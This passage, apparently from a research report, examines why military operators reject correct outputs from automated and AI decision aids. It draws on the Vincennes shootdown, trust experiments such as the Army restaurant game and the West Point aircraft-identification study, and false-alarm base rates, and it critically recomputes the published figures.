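The official investigation does not support that account. Crowe wrote in his endorsement of Fogarty's report that Aegis "was never advertised as being capable of identifying the type of aircraft", which remained a matter for human judgement. An operator first labelled the track "unknown assumed enemy" under a standing order covering every aircraft that took off from Iran. A crew member also entered the next label, "F-14". The nearest thing to a correct identification aboard the Vincennes was an officer's call of "possible COMAIR".

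Aegis supplied correct raw data consistent with an airliner. The crew misread some of it, misreported some and left the rest unchecked. In August 1988, Time's *Blaming Men Not Machines* reported from leaked findings that sailors had misread the radar data. That is closer to the official account than the later claim that they overruled an identification.

Overruling an identification could be a sign of under-trust, but nobody in the investigation's account of the Vincennes said that they doubted Aegis. The coordinator thought he was passing on what the system showed, and the adviser trusted the coordinator. Raising their trust in Aegis might not have changed anything, but showing the word "climbing" in large letters beside the track might have.

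The case is limited evidence of how the crew would have treated an AI classifier, because Aegis was conventional automation. A classifier given the height, course and transponder code from the main computer might have displayed "probably civilian" and forced the officers to confront the contradiction. They might equally have decided that an attacker posing as an airliner had fooled it, since they were under orders to take that tactic seriously. One disaster also cannot show how often crews set correct data aside. Investigators examined this engagement because it ended so badly, and a crew that misread a height and then held its fire would have left no comparable record. The case does show that a correct output can be on a screen in the room and still play no part in the decision.

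### Displays and training after 1988

Fogarty recommended adding an option to show altitude on the large screens and finding a way to make the transponder panel follow the selected aircraft automatically. Crowe visited a mock-up of the Aegis control room with the Secretary of Defense, Frank Carlucci, and asked for more work on the displays. Crowe wanted commanders to be able to pick out crucial information and to see whether an aircraft was climbing or descending without shifting their attention between screens.

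Fogarty also proposed that some of the drones in live missile exercises imitate airliners, including their transponder codes, and fly close to simulated attackers. Crews would then practise holding fire as well as shooting. He asked for more research on combat stress too, and Crist suggested measuring its effects during battle simulations.

The Office of Naval Research then started the Tactical Decision Making Under Stress (TADMUS) programme. *Toward Development of a Tactical Decision Making Under Stress Integrated Trainer*, by McCarthy, Johnston and Paris, traces the programme to both the Vincennes and Stark incidents. The Vincennes's commander had fired on a harmless aircraft, while the Stark's had held fire against a dangerous one, so simply teaching crews to be more cautious or more aggressive would have made one of the two errors more likely.

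TADMUS researchers put teams through air-defence scenarios in a simulated Aegis control room, varying the workload and the ambiguity of the tracks. They also built a prototype decision aid that showed the evidence about a track and let a commander compare competing explanations for it. For Flight 655, such a display could have shown the steady climb next to the theory that the aircraft was attacking. The programme tested training and decision aids separately for its first seven years, and then together. Its work later contributed to a trainer that crews could use aboard ship.

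## Self-confidence, knowledge of AI and the rejection of correct advice

An operator can think well of a system and still reject its correct outputs, because the choice also depends on how accurate the operator believes their own judgment is. Suppose an operator classifies vehicles correctly 60% of the time and the system does so 75% of the time, with independent errors. Over 100 vehicles they will disagree about 45 times, and the system will be right in 30 of those cases. An operator who cannot tell when the system is right should accept its output every time, which would raise their accuracy from 60% to 75%. But an operator who believes they are right 85% of the time will expect to be right in most of the disagreements, so they will keep their own answer even if they know the system's accuracy.

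Knowledge of AI could matter too, although the direction of its effect is less obvious. People may refuse to rely on AI because they know nothing about it, but those who know a lot may be quick to see its limits. Researchers have looked for these effects in a game study by the US Army Research Laboratory and in an aircraft-identification task given to civilians in nine countries and later to American cadets. The main results are weaker evidence of under-trust than they appear, because none is limited to cases where a correct AI output contradicted the person's first judgement.

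### The Army's restaurant game

The U.S. Army's press release *Most people overlook artificial intelligence despite flawless advice* (July 2019) quoted the Army scientist James Schaffer as saying that "two-thirds of human decisions disagreed with the AI" in an online game. Schaffer, O'Donovan and colleagues (2019) described the experiment in full in *I Can Do Better Than Your AI*. The players were 529 online workers, not soldiers. They came from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, and each earned three dollars.

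In the game, three diners repeatedly eat out together and split the bill equally. Each orders either a cheap hot dog or an expensive lobster. If all three order hot dogs, each gets 20 points. A diner who orders lobster while the others order hot dogs gets 24, but if everyone orders lobster, each gets about 13. In any single round, a diner scores more by ordering lobster, whatever the others order. Over many rounds, a diner can score more by ordering hot dogs if this leads the others to do the same.

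The other two diners were programs that usually copied the player's previous order, but sometimes ordered lobster after the player's hot dog or a hot dog after the player's lobster. The rates of these two exceptions determined which dish was better in the long run. The researchers changed the rates between the three games, which lasted 55 to 60 rounds each. An AI adviser called the Dining Guru estimated the rates from the orders so far and recommended a dish. Players saw the recommendation only if they moved the mouse over the adviser, and the researchers had told them that it would not always be right.

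The adviser had twelve versions, and the word "flawless" in the Army's headline fits only those without deliberate errors. Even these recommended the best dish in only 78% of rounds, because they had little information about the other diners early in each game. The players chose the best dish in 59% of rounds. The most error-prone advisers recommended it in 60%, so the average player would have done no worse by following even the worst version.

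Before the game, players rated how familiar they were with games of this kind. After some training, they took an eleven-question test on the rules and on which dish to choose in various situations. Those who claimed more familiarity tended to score lower on the test, and they also followed the adviser less. Converted into percentage points, the published results imply that a player one standard deviation above average in claimed familiarity followed the advice about 7 percentage points less often. The press release adds that such players performed "significantly worse". The difference was statistically significant, but the same conversion puts it at only about 1 percentage point.

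Oddly, the players who claimed more familiarity with the game also reported trusting the adviser more. Schaffer and colleagues suggest that these players thought the advice was good but believed they could do better, like the overconfident operator in the example. They also suggest that some players may have claimed to trust the adviser out of politeness. Alternatively, some players may have tended to agree with most statements in the questionnaire, which would make them appear both familiar with the game and trusting of the adviser. If they were also paying little attention, they would play badly and seldom ask for advice. The researchers removed players who gave the same answer to every question, but that would not catch players who agreed with most statements but not all.

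Claimed familiarity is only an indirect measure of overconfidence. *Knowing About Knowing* measures it more directly by distinguishing people who overestimate their own performance on the task from those who judge it accurately.

### Ignoring advice without looking at it

The claim that two-thirds of decisions disagreed with the AI matches the paper's average adherence of 33%, but it is probably misleading. In a game with only two dishes, a player who never looked at the advice would still often order what the adviser recommended. If that player chose the best dish 59% of the time and the adviser was right 78% of the time, they would agree in about 55% of rounds by chance. For the true rate of agreement to be as low as 33%, players would have had to deliberately choose against the advice.

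More likely, the researchers counted rounds in which a player never asked for advice as rounds in which the player did not follow it. The 33% would then mostly reflect how rarely players consulted the adviser. The paper also reports that players who claimed more familiarity opened the adviser less often, which supports this reading.

An operator who never opens a correct warning loses as much as one who reads and dismisses it, but only the dismissal shows how someone responds when a system contradicts them. The game study provides little evidence about such responses, but it suggests that overconfidence could cause harm earlier, by leading people to think they do not need to check. The air-warfare adviser aboard the Vincennes also did not check a correct reading, although he was confident in his colleagues rather than in himself.

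The experiment cannot support the U.S. Army release's further conclusion that making the system more accurate would not persuade these players to use it, because nobody told the players how accurate their adviser was and its errors were hard to spot. In the versions that required players to enter their own estimates of the other diners' behaviour, errors did reduce adherence. Players also had little reason to try hard, since the paper mentions no payment for points. Schaffer and colleagues acknowledge that people might behave differently if their choices carried more risk, and they planned a follow-up with monetary rewards.

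### Identifying aircraft in nine countries

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) describes a much larger experiment, run in 2022, that used a task closer to military work. The participants were about 1,000 adults in each of nine countries: Australia, Britain, China, France, Japan, Russia, South Korea, Sweden and the United States. The samples were representative of the adult population except in China and Russia, where they covered only city residents.

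Participants looked at a picture of an aircraft and decided whether it belonged to their own country's military or to an adversary's. They had a guide to three identifying features: the taper of the wings and the shapes of the wing tips and tail. After five untimed practice rounds with immediate feedback, they completed ten scored rounds. In the five easier rounds, part of the aircraft was hidden but participants could still work out the answer. In the five harder ones, one of the three features was completely hidden. Participants had either ten or seven seconds to answer.

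After each answer, a supposed team member, either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, usually offered its own identification, and the participant could keep or change their answer. The researchers described the team member either as having "undergone extensive testing and training" for the task or as still being in testing. They also chose at random whether the advice was correct. In about one round in nine, participants received no advice and had no chance to change their answer.

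Four of the eight kinds of advice were correct and four were wrong, so the advice was right only about half the time, which is no better than chance on a task with two possible answers. A participant who was right 77% of the time would have fallen to about 50% by accepting all of it. Participants could not have known this, and those who were told that the system had passed extensive testing had some reason to trust the advice. The experiment can therefore show how people respond to advice that sounds reliable, but not that anyone trusted the AI less than its accuracy warranted, because advice no better than chance warrants no trust.

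People changed their answer in 23% of the rounds with advice. They switched most often when the advice came from a well-tested human analyst. When the adviser was still in testing, they switched more often for an AI than for a human, so they did not show a general dislike of algorithms.

### Self-confidence and skill

Horowitz and Kahn expected confident people to take less notice of advice. They cite earlier work by Chong and colleagues, who found that self-confidence was the main influence on whether people accepted AI advice. Horowitz and Kahn measured self-confidence by the number of practice rounds a person got right, assuming that people would learn from the feedback how good they were. Participants who got every practice round wrong changed their answer after AI advice more than 25% of the time, compared with 18% for those who got every round right.

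Practice scores measure skill as well as confidence, though, and skilled people should switch less. Suppose someone's first answer is right in 80 out of 100 rounds, and the advice is correct in half of the rounds. The advice will contradict them 50 times, and in 40 of those cases their first answer will have been right. Only the other 10 offer a chance to correct a mistake, so if they switch 18 times, at least 8 of those switches replace a right answer with a wrong one. They might still be rejecting some correct advice, but an overall switching rate of 18% gives no reason to think so, and could just as easily be a sign that they accept too much advice.

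The best performers changed their answer about 20% of the time for a well-tested AI and about 24% of the time for a well-tested human analyst. Skill does not easily explain this difference, because both advisers were right equally often. Participants with lower practice scores also switched for the well-tested human about 24% of the time. The difference could mean that people who know they are good at a task are more willing to overrule a machine than a colleague. However, the gap is small, and the researchers were not specifically looking for it.

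A direct test would hold skill constant and change only how confident people feel, for example by giving equally able participants different feedback about their performance. Neither experiment did this, so the evidence that confidence itself causes people to reject correct advice is suggestive at best.

### How knowledge of AI relates to switching

The central claim of the nine-country study is that people's reliance on AI depends on how much they know about it. Horowitz and Kahn expected people with almost no background in AI to avoid relying on it, and people with a little background to rely on it too much because they would overestimate how well they understood it. They expected people with a lot of background to know its limits and rely on it about as much as they should.

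The prediction draws on the Dunning–Kruger effect, the tendency of people with little skill or knowledge to overestimate how much they have. Schaffer and colleagues used the same effect to predict the reverse, that overconfident people would use an AI less. The two predictions are compatible because they concern confidence in different things. Someone who overrates their own ability to identify aircraft has a reason to ignore an AI, while someone who overrates their understanding of AI may trust it too readily. The same person could overrate both, and their reliance on the AI would then depend on which mistake was larger.

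To test their prediction, Horowitz and Kahn combined three measures into an index of AI background that runs from 0 to 1. Knowledge, measured by two quiz questions, made up a fifth of the index. Familiarity, such as having read about AI in the news, and experience, such as programming or using applications that contain AI, made up two fifths each. Only 25 of about 9,000 people answered both quiz questions correctly.

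The researchers then fitted a curve to the rounds with AI advice. If *B* is a person's score on the index, and other characteristics are held constant, the curve is:

$$\log(\text{odds of switching}) = \text{constant} + 1.289\,B - 1.547\,B^2$$

With a positive term and a negative squared term, the odds of switching first rise with background and then fall. Horowitz and Kahn report that the probability is 20% for people with the least background, rises to 25%, and falls to 16% for those with the most.

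The rise is better supported than the fall. The curve peaks at an index score of about 0.42, but the average score was 0.23 and three-quarters of participants scored below about 0.31, so for most participants, more background in AI went with more switching. The simple averages, which are not adjusted for other characteristics, peak earlier, at around the average score. The figure of 16% also appears to describe a score of 1, but the highest score in the summary table is 0.86, where the same formula gives about 19%. The very few people who knew the most about AI therefore switched about as often as those who knew the least.

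The researchers call the low end of the curve "algorithm aversion", but the curve shows only how often participants switched answers, without separating correct advice from wrong. An additional analysis in the appendix looks at whether switches helped. Among participants with low practice scores, the share of switches that went from a wrong answer to a right one rose from about 50% to nearly 70% as AI background increased. This suggests that people who know more about AI may choose better when to accept its advice. But the analysis covers only people who switched, so it leaves out everyone who kept a wrong answer after seeing correct advice.

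Participants with above-average trust in AI were much more likely to switch when told that the algorithm had passed extensive testing. The description mattered less to those with below-average trust. If operators behave the same way, those who distrust AI most will be the hardest to persuade with test results.

### The same task at West Point

In 2025, 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point did the same aircraft task. The researchers compared them with 702 members of the nine-country sample who were aged 25 or under and had attended university.

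Cadets got 77% of their practice rounds right, while the matched members of the public got 52%, barely better than guessing. The cadets also had more background in AI, with an average index score of 0.41 against 0.25. About 14% of them answered both quiz questions correctly.

The cadets were more likely than the public to find AI exciting and to see benefits in it, but also more likely to worry about its dangers. Among the public, people who thought AI was more accurate than humans outnumbered those who disagreed by 27 percentage points, whereas among cadets those who disagreed were ahead by 7 points. Even so, the two groups scored almost the same on an overall index of trust in AI, at 0.61 for the cadets and 0.59 for the public.

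Cadets changed their answers less often than the public did, whoever gave the advice. They switched in 8.5% of rounds when the adviser was described as well tested and 4.6% when it was described as still in testing. Whether the adviser was an AI or a human made almost no difference (6.5% against 6.1%), so there is no sign that the cadets objected to algorithms in particular. The researchers see the response to testing as evidence of well-calibrated trust. This response was sensible given that the cadets had only the description to go on, but advisers described as well tested and those described as still in testing were equally unreliable.

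To find out how the advice affected accuracy, the researchers looked at the easier rounds in which participants received AI advice:

| | West Point cadets | Matched public |
|---|---|---|
| Rounds counted | 516 | 1,592 |
| Followed wrong advice ("automation bias") | 20 (3.9%) | 143 (9.0%) |
| Rejected correct advice ("algorithm aversion") | 229 (44.4%) | 718 (45.1%) |

The researchers had expected more education and knowledge of AI to reduce both errors. The cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often as the public, but their rate of "algorithm aversion" was almost the same, which the researchers took as evidence against their hypothesis. They also concluded that both groups were much more inclined to discount correct advice than to accept wrong advice.

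### What the figure of 44% counts

According to the paper, the researchers counted only rounds in which the advice contradicted the participant's first answer. Even then, 44.4% would not be the rate at which participants rejected correct advice, because the total would include wrong advice too. But the number of rounds suggests that the researchers did not apply this filter.

The 236 cadets each completed five easier rounds, making 1,180 in total. AI advice appeared in 44% of rounds, which would be about 519 of the easier ones. The table lists 516, so it seems to include every easier round with AI advice, whether or not the advice contradicted the cadet. The same calculation for the public gives about 1,580 rounds, and the table lists 1,592.

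If the researchers had kept only the rounds in which the advice contradicted the participant's answer, about half of them would have remained. A cadet who is right 77% of the time disagrees with 77% of wrong advice and 23% of correct advice. If half of the advice is correct, the cadet disagrees with 50% of it overall, and this holds at any skill level. In that case, the table should show about 260 rounds for the cadets and 800 for the public.

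Many of the 229 "rejections" were therefore probably cases in which a cadet gave the right answer, received matching advice from the AI and kept that answer. If the advice was correct in half of the 516 rounds, or 258, cadets who were right 77% of the time would have had nothing to change in about 199 of those rounds.

This way of counting also makes "algorithm aversion" look far more common than automation bias, even if people have no such tendency. A participant who never changed an answer would score about 50% for aversion and 0% for automation bias, despite treating correct and wrong advice the same way. The figures of 44.4% and 45.1% are both close to that 50% ceiling, which leaves little room for a difference between the groups to show.

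### Estimating the true rejection rate

Any rough estimate of how often cadets rejected correct advice that contradicted them depends on some assumptions. The estimates here were calculated for this report and do not appear in the paper.

If exactly half of the advice was correct, cadets received correct advice in 258 rounds. The researchers counted 229 of these as rejections, so cadets switched to the correct answer in the other 29. If cadets' first answers were as accurate as during practice, they were wrong in 23% of the 258 rounds, or about 59. They switched in 29 of those and kept a wrong answer in 30, a rejection rate of 51%.

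The estimate is sensitive to the exact split between correct and wrong advice because it depends on the small difference between two large numbers. The paper's overall switching rate provides a check, but the paper reports two different values for it. The cadets' rate is 14% in a table of summary statistics and 6.5% in the discussion of results, and the public's is 23% and 11.6% respectively. Applying each rate to the 516 rounds and subtracting the 20 switches to wrong advice gives a different number of switches to correct advice, and so a different rejection rate.

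| Assumption | Cadets wrong at first, advice correct | Switched | Kept wrong answer | Cadets' rejection rate | Public's rejection rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Higher switching rate (14%; public 23%) | 65 | 52 | 13 | 20% | 51% |
| Half of the advice was correct | 59 | 29 | 30 | 51% | 80% |
| Lower switching rate (6.5%; public 11.6%) | 56 | 13 | 43 | 77% | 89% |

Cadets may also have been less accurate in the scored rounds, which had a time limit and partly hidden aircraft. If their first answers were right only 70% of the time, the three estimates for cadets rise to 38%, 63% and 82%. The published numbers are so far consistent with cadets rejecting anywhere from a fifth to four-fifths of the correct advice that contradicted their first answers.

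Under each assumption in the table, the cadets rejected correct advice less often than the public did, so the two groups may have differed even though the paper reports equal percentages for them. The public's first answers were wrong more often, so correct advice contradicted them more often, and they seem to have kept their wrong answers in a larger share of those cases. But this assumes that the cadets' first answers were more accurate than the public's in the scored rounds, as they were during practice. If they were no more accurate, the middle estimate for cadets would be 77%, close to the public's 80%.

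The finding on wrong advice is more secure, and it would probably be stronger if only advice that contradicted a person's first answer were counted. If half of the advice was wrong and first answers were as accurate as in practice, wrong advice contradicted cadets' right answers about 199 times, and they followed it in 20 of those cases (10%). It contradicted the public's right answers about 414 times, and they followed it in 143 (35%). The researchers' own statistical model, which covers only rounds with wrong advice, also predicts a clear gap, with cadets following such advice 8.3% of the time and the public 18.2%.

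The cadets over-trusted the AI less than the public did, but the researchers did not find that the cadets also rejected correct advice less often. They may have missed such a difference because of how they counted. They caution that their measure cannot separate distrust of the AI from participants' confidence in their own first answers, and in many rounds that confidence was justified.

### Why the cadets did better

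The statistical model provides no evidence that the cadets' greater knowledge of AI explains their resistance to wrong advice. The gap between cadets and the public remained after the researchers adjusted for AI background, trust in AI, practice accuracy, age and sex. None of those characteristics predicted whether a person would follow wrong advice.

The researchers suggest that West Point's education and training may be responsible. The experiment cannot test this, because it did not compare cadets before and after training or compare them with similar applicants who did not attend. The cadets also answered three years after the public. The researchers argue that the gap does not invalidate the comparison, although they accept that some of the cadets' greater background in AI reflects the spread of AI tools since 2022. The groups also differed in nationality and motivation. A future officer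 may take an aircraft-identification task more seriously than someone filling in an online survey.

Skill at the task could still have helped in a way that the model did not capture. In an easier round, a cadet who knows which wing shape belongs to which side can check the advice against the picture and change their answer only when the advice is right. A cadet who is guessing has no basis for deciding whether to change. Five practice rounds measure this skill only crudely, so adjusting for them would not remove its full effect.

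## How earlier errors and false alarms lead operators to ignore correct outputs

The cadets at West Point had only a short description of their adviser, but an operator who has worked with a system for months also remembers some of its mistakes. Those memories can lead the operator to reject later correct outputs, and rejecting them can keep the operator from learning that the system deserved more trust.

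### Losing confidence after seeing a mistake

Dietvorst and colleagues ran five experiments on how people react to an algorithm's mistakes. In the largest, 1,036 online workers guessed where US states ranked, from 1 to 50, for the number of airline passengers departing in 2011. They had five facts about each state, such as its population rank and number of major airports, and a statistical model made forecasts from the same facts. Some participants first saw the model's forecasts for ten states next to the true ranks, some made ten forecasts of their own and saw how they did, some did both, and the rest did neither. Each participant then chose whether their own forecast or the model's for one more state would determine a bonus of up to one dollar.

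*Reproducing the original findings*, an online chapter that reruns the analysis on the original data, lists the choices in each group. As percentages, they are:

| What participants had seen | Participants | Chose the model |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 267 | 54% |
| Their own forecasts | 261 | 60% |
| The model's forecasts | 253 | 44% |
| Both | 255 | 42% |

The model's forecasts were off by about four places on average and the participants' by about eight, so participants would have done better to bet on the model. Seeing the model perform reduced the share who bet on it from 57% to 43%. Seeing their own larger mistakes did not make participants less willing to rely on their own forecasts.

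Some loss of confidence was reasonable, because participants had started with inflated expectations. Those who had seen no forecasts expected the model to rank 30 of the 50 states exactly right, but it ranked only six correctly. Those who had seen the model's forecasts expected about 15, which was still too many. But participants who had seen both sets of forecasts estimated the model's average error at 6.5 places and their own at 8.3, and 58% of them still bet on themselves. These estimates are averages, so some of the people who rejected the model may have believed that they were more accurate.

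This experiment was a larger repeat of one with 410 people. Among participants who had seen the model outperform them, the effect was statistically significant only in the repeat. Even then, 43% of the people who had never seen the model perform also rejected it, so seeing its errors explains only about 15 percentage points of the rejections. Participants chose before seeing the model's forecast for the final state, so they were not rejecting a particular output.

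Rates of rejection were even higher in experiments where students looked for soldiers in photographs of Fort Sill. In one experiment that Dzindolet and colleagues describe, 81% of students chose their own answers over those of a far better program. In another, by Moes and colleagues, the program made half as many errors as the students over 200 trials, and 67% still chose to ignore it after learning this. These percentages alone cannot show that the program's errors were the reason, since the students might have preferred their own answers from the start.

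*The role of trust in automation reliance*, a 2003 paper from the same research group, examined errors more directly in three studies with students at Cameron University. The students at first considered the program trustworthy. After seeing it make mistakes, they distrusted even a reliable version, unless the researchers had explained why it might err.

Errors do not always make people stop relying on automation, though. When students saw the program's verdict before answering, they were more likely to err by following it than by ignoring it, even when it was right only 60% of the time. Dzindolet and colleagues also cite experiments by Lee and Moray in which people ran a simulated orange juice plant for two hours a day over three days and could switch each part between manual and automatic control. One part failed periodically. Participants rarely changed their settings during a session,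 even after failures, although other researchers had predicted that trust would drop quickly after a failure and recover slowly.

### Why a machine's mistake may count for more

People may judge machines harshly because they expect more of them. *Human vs. Algorithmic Auditors* (2025) cites the Fort Sill researchers' finding that people often believe algorithms perform almost perfectly, and Renier and colleagues' finding that people lose trust in algorithms faster after errors, regardless of how serious the error is. An operator who expects a detector to miss 5% of targets learns almost nothing from a single miss, but one who expects it to be right every time will see that miss as proof that something is wrong with it.

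Reich, Kaju and Maglio (2022) found another reason in seven studies of consumers. Participants tended to avoid algorithmic advice because they assumed that algorithms, unlike people, cannot learn from mistakes. Participants in the airline experiment also rated themselves better than the model at learning from mistakes. Reich and colleagues say this assumption is often wrong, but it may be correct for military software that stays the same between updates. If such a program mistakes a tractor for a missile launcher, it will probably do so again, whereas an analyst might remember the correction. The operator is right to be wary when the program reports a launcher on farmland, but the mistake is little evidence of how well the program recognises ships.

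Later research is divided on how long the damage lasts, or whether it happens at all. *Algorithmic Transparency in Forecasting Support Systems* (2024) cites further experiments by Prahl and Van Swol in which people relied less on algorithmic advice after seeing it err. Leffrang, Bösch and Müller (2023), in *Do People Recover from Algorithm Aversion?*, found no such reaction. Their 87 British participants managed flood defences and decided how high to stack sandbags beside a river. In each of ten rounds, they predicted the water level, saw a forecast, revised their prediction and then learned the actual level. Half believed the forecasts came from an algorithm and half believed they came from a human expert, but both groups saw the same forecasts.

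The first of the ten forecasts was badly wrong, and anyone who followed it lost 30% of their starting money. The other nine were good. After the bad forecast, people did not turn away from the algorithm more than from the expert, and their use of the algorithm's advice rose more over the later rounds. Across the experiment, they moved 40% of the way towards the algorithm's forecasts and 31% towards the expert's.

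The sample was small. Leffrang and colleagues calculated that they needed about 100 people to detect a medium-sized effect, so they could easily have missed a smaller one. The screen also showed the adviser's average error over the previous 34 periods, which gave participants a good reason to dismiss the first forecast as a fluke. An operator whose system displays no such record might take an early failure as typical.

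MIT's *How we really judge AI* describes a review of 163 studies in which Lu and colleagues tried to reconcile the conflicting results. They proposed that people favour AI when they think it is more capable than a person and the task does not call for personal treatment. Identifying a vehicle does not call for personal treatment, so if they are right, operators' reactions would depend mainly on how capable they think the system is. A visible error would matter only as far as it changed that opinion.

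### When most alarms are false

A warning system can be very accurate and still be wrong most of the times it sounds an alarm, because threats are rare. Suppose one radar contact in 1,000 is a threat, and a system detects 99% of threats and wrongly flags 1% of harmless contacts. Among 100,000 contacts there are 100 threats, and the system flags 99 of them. It also flags 999 of the 99,900 harmless contacts. The chance that an alarm is real is therefore:

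$$P(\text{threat} \mid \text{alarm}) = \frac{99}{99 + 999} \approx 9\%$$

Operators hear roughly ten false alarms for every real one. If they get used to dismissing false alarms, they will dismiss the real one too. Psychologists call this the "cry wolf" effect.

An operator who correctly believes that an alarm has a 9% chance of being real is right not to fire on the alarm alone, but that doesn't justify ignoring it. The alarm has raised the chance of a threat from 0.1% to 9%, and if a second, equally accurate sensor with independent errors also flags the contact, the chance rises to 91% by Bayes' rule. If a check would reliably stop a real threat, it is worth making whenever the harm from a missed threat is more than about 11 times the burden of checking, as it is when the threat is an incoming missile and the check is a glance at another screen.

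Checking every alarm is harder when checks take time. If 10,000 contacts a day produce 110 alarms and each check takes five minutes, an operator would need about nine hours to check them all. An operator with an eight-hour watch and other duties has to skip some, however much they trust the system. The fault lies with whoever set the alarm threshold or the number of people on watch.

Genuine under-trust begins when an operator comes to believe that alarms are meaningless. Even an attentive operator can form this belief by chance, because there is a 15% probability that the first 20 alarms will all be false. Under-trust can also occur when engineers improve a system but operators keep treating it like the old one.

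### Setting the threshold for the people who use it

A less sensitive system could catch more threats in practice if operators took its alarms more seriously. Suppose engineers raise the alarm threshold so that the system detects 90% of threats and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless contacts. About 47% of its alarms would then be real. The operator response rates in the table are illustrative and are set equal to the share of alarms that are real.

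| Per 100,000 contacts, 100 of them threats | Sensitive setting | Higher threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Real alarms | 99 | 90 |
| False alarms | 999 | 100 |
| Share of alarms that are real | 9% | 47% |
| Threats caught if operators answer every alarm | 99 | 90 |
| Threats caught if they answer at the rate alarms are real | 9 | 43 |

The sensitive setting is better than the higher threshold if operators answer every alarm, but it catches only about a fifth as many threats if they respond as assumed in the last row. To match the higher threshold, they would have to answer 43% of the sensitive system's alarms, even though 91% of those alarms are false. Dzindolet and colleagues cite a 1985 analysis by Sorkin and Woods, which similarly concluded that in monitoring tasks, the threshold at which a machine performs best alone is not always the one at which the machine and its operator perform best together.

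There is little direct military evidence on how often operators ignore alarms. The Army report by Dzindolet and colleagues relies on Parasuraman and Riley's accounts of real disasters in which people ignored warnings, and on laboratory work by Bliss and colleagues, who found that publicising an alarm's trustworthiness reduced the cry wolf effect. Like the Vincennes case, those disasters cannot show how often people ignore alarms. False alarms also do not always reduce trust. In a mine-detection experiment where people had both a human and an automated adviser, the automated adviser's false-alarm rate did not affect their trust in it.

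The Fort Sill experiments cannot fill the gap because about half of the photographs shown to the students contained a soldier, whereas a crew may wait months for a real attack. With that share of soldiers, a program that is right 90% of the time, both on photographs with a soldier and on those without, is also right in about 90% of its "present" verdicts. If only one photograph in 1,000 contained a soldier, fewer than 1% of the same program's "present" verdicts would be right.

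Rare threats also make it difficult to say how reliable an aid must be to be worth using. Monfort (2017), in *Performance, trust, and workload in an automation-aided visual search task*, cites earlier meta-analyses which found that aids tend to help people when they are more than 70% reliable and hinder them when they are less reliable. He cautions against applying this average to soldiers searching for vehicles without further research. The warning system in the example classifies 99% of all contacts correctly, far above the 70% threshold, but an operator who responds only to its alarms will find 91% of them false.

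An enemy could also produce false alarms on purpose. Thompson (2021), a US Marine Corps captain, argues in the master's thesis *Influencing Trust in Human and Artificial Intelligence Teaming Through Heuristics* that undermining an adversary's trust in its AI could reduce the adversary's performance. Users who do not trust a system may stop using it, or monitor it so closely that they lose the advantage of its speed. For example, an enemy could use cheap decoys to set off an air-defence alarm every night. After a few weeks, it would be hard to tell whether the crew were ignoring alarms out of indifference or good judgement.

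### Never finding out that a rejected output was correct

Suppose a program flags a truck as a missile launcher, but an analyst thinks it is a fuel tanker and moves on. If the program was right, the analyst may never find out, because they saw no reason to send a drone for a closer look.

The management scientists Francis de Véricourt and Huseyin Gurkan analysed this problem in *Is Your Machine Better Than You? You May Never Know*. They considered a supervisor who receives repeated high-stakes recommendations from a machine, such as whether to perform a biopsy. The supervisor makes the best choice they can in each case, but learns whether the machine was right only if they decide to act. If they decide against a biopsy, their opinion of the machine stays the same. De Véricourt and Gurkan showed that such a supervisor may never find out whether the machine is better, and may keep regularly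 overruling it forever.

Neuroscience News' *Learning Bias, Not Distrust* presents this as a discovery about how people behave, but the study is a mathematical model with no participants. The model shows that persistent overruling can occur without any dislike of machines, but not how much of the overruling in hospitals or armed forces results from learning bias.

A couple of early errors could have a permanent effect, as an example with invented numbers shows. A program's warnings are correct 70% of the time, but an analyst believes the figure is 40%, about as firmly as if they had seen two correct warnings out of five. They investigate a warning only if they think it has at least a 30% chance of being correct. If the first two warnings are wrong, the analyst's imagined record becomes two out of seven, or 29%, and they stop investigating. Their estimate then stays at 29% however good the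 program is, because they no longer find out whether its warnings are correct. This would happen to about one analyst in eleven, while a colleague whose first two warnings were correct would reach 57% and keep checking.

Too much trust in the program's warnings would correct itself in this example, because the analyst would keep investigating and finding mistakes. Too much trust in its "harmless" labels would persist, because if the program gives that label to a launcher and the analyst agrees, nobody looks at that truck either. The supervisor in de Véricourt and Gurkan's model can also end up wrongly believing that the machine is better.

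Operators who never learn the truth may also judge a system against their own answers. Suppose an operator classifies vehicles correctly 80% of the time and a system does so 90% of the time, with independent errors. Over 200 vehicles they will disagree about 52 times, and the system will be right in 36 of those cases. An operator who counts every disagreement as a system error will conclude that the system is wrong 26% of the time, instead of 10%. A less accurate operator would disagree with the system more often and so underrate it further.

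This may help explain why the flood-defence players started relying on the algorithm again after its poor early performance. They learned the actual water level in every round, whether or not they had taken the advice, so they could see when ignoring it had led to a worse result. An analyst who dismisses a warning learns whether it was correct only if someone else follows up the case and reports back.

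### When one unreliable drone affects trust in the others

An operator who supervises several machines may trust all of them less after one makes a mistake, which researchers call the pull-down effect. *Study on fighter pilots and drone swarms sheds light on the dynamics* (Dolan, 2024) describes an experiment in which Joseph Lyons of the US Air Force Research Laboratory and colleagues tested whether this effect, known from laboratory tasks, would appear among professionals.

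In one study, an unreliable drone increased fighter pilots' workload but did not significantly lower their trust in the reliable drones flying with it. Giving the drones different names and suggesting that they had different capabilities made no detectable difference. The thirteen experienced pilots, some of them retired, flew six scenarios in a realistic cockpit simulator. In each scenario they monitored four drones, reported any odd behaviour and chose one drone to strike a ground target. One drone was unreliable in four of the scenarios, and all four drones worked perfectly in the other two.

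The result is encouraging, but with only 13 pilots, the experiment could have missed a real pull-down effect. Lyons called the sample "pretty small" and said the study should be replicated. The pilots' expertise also may not be what protected them, because the experiment as Dolan describes it had no group of novices flying the same scenarios. Novices might have told the drones apart just as well in a simulator where the faulty one was easy to spot.

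Keeping trust separate for each drone is also not always right. If all four run the same recognition software and one mistakes a school bus for an armoured vehicle, the other three would probably make the same mistake from the same angle, and a pilot who still trusted them fully would be over-trusting them. But if the drone erred because its camera was damaged, its mistake is no reason to doubt the others. The pilot needs to know what caused the first error before deciding how much to trust the other drones.

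## How high stakes and unexplained outputs raise rejection

An operator who has never seen a system make a mistake may still refuse to act on its output if acting could kill people. Horowitz and Kahn cite research in which people became more cautious about trusting algorithms as the stakes rose. Few decisions carry higher stakes than approving a strike, and an officer may have to decide whether to approve one from an identification that the system doesn't explain.

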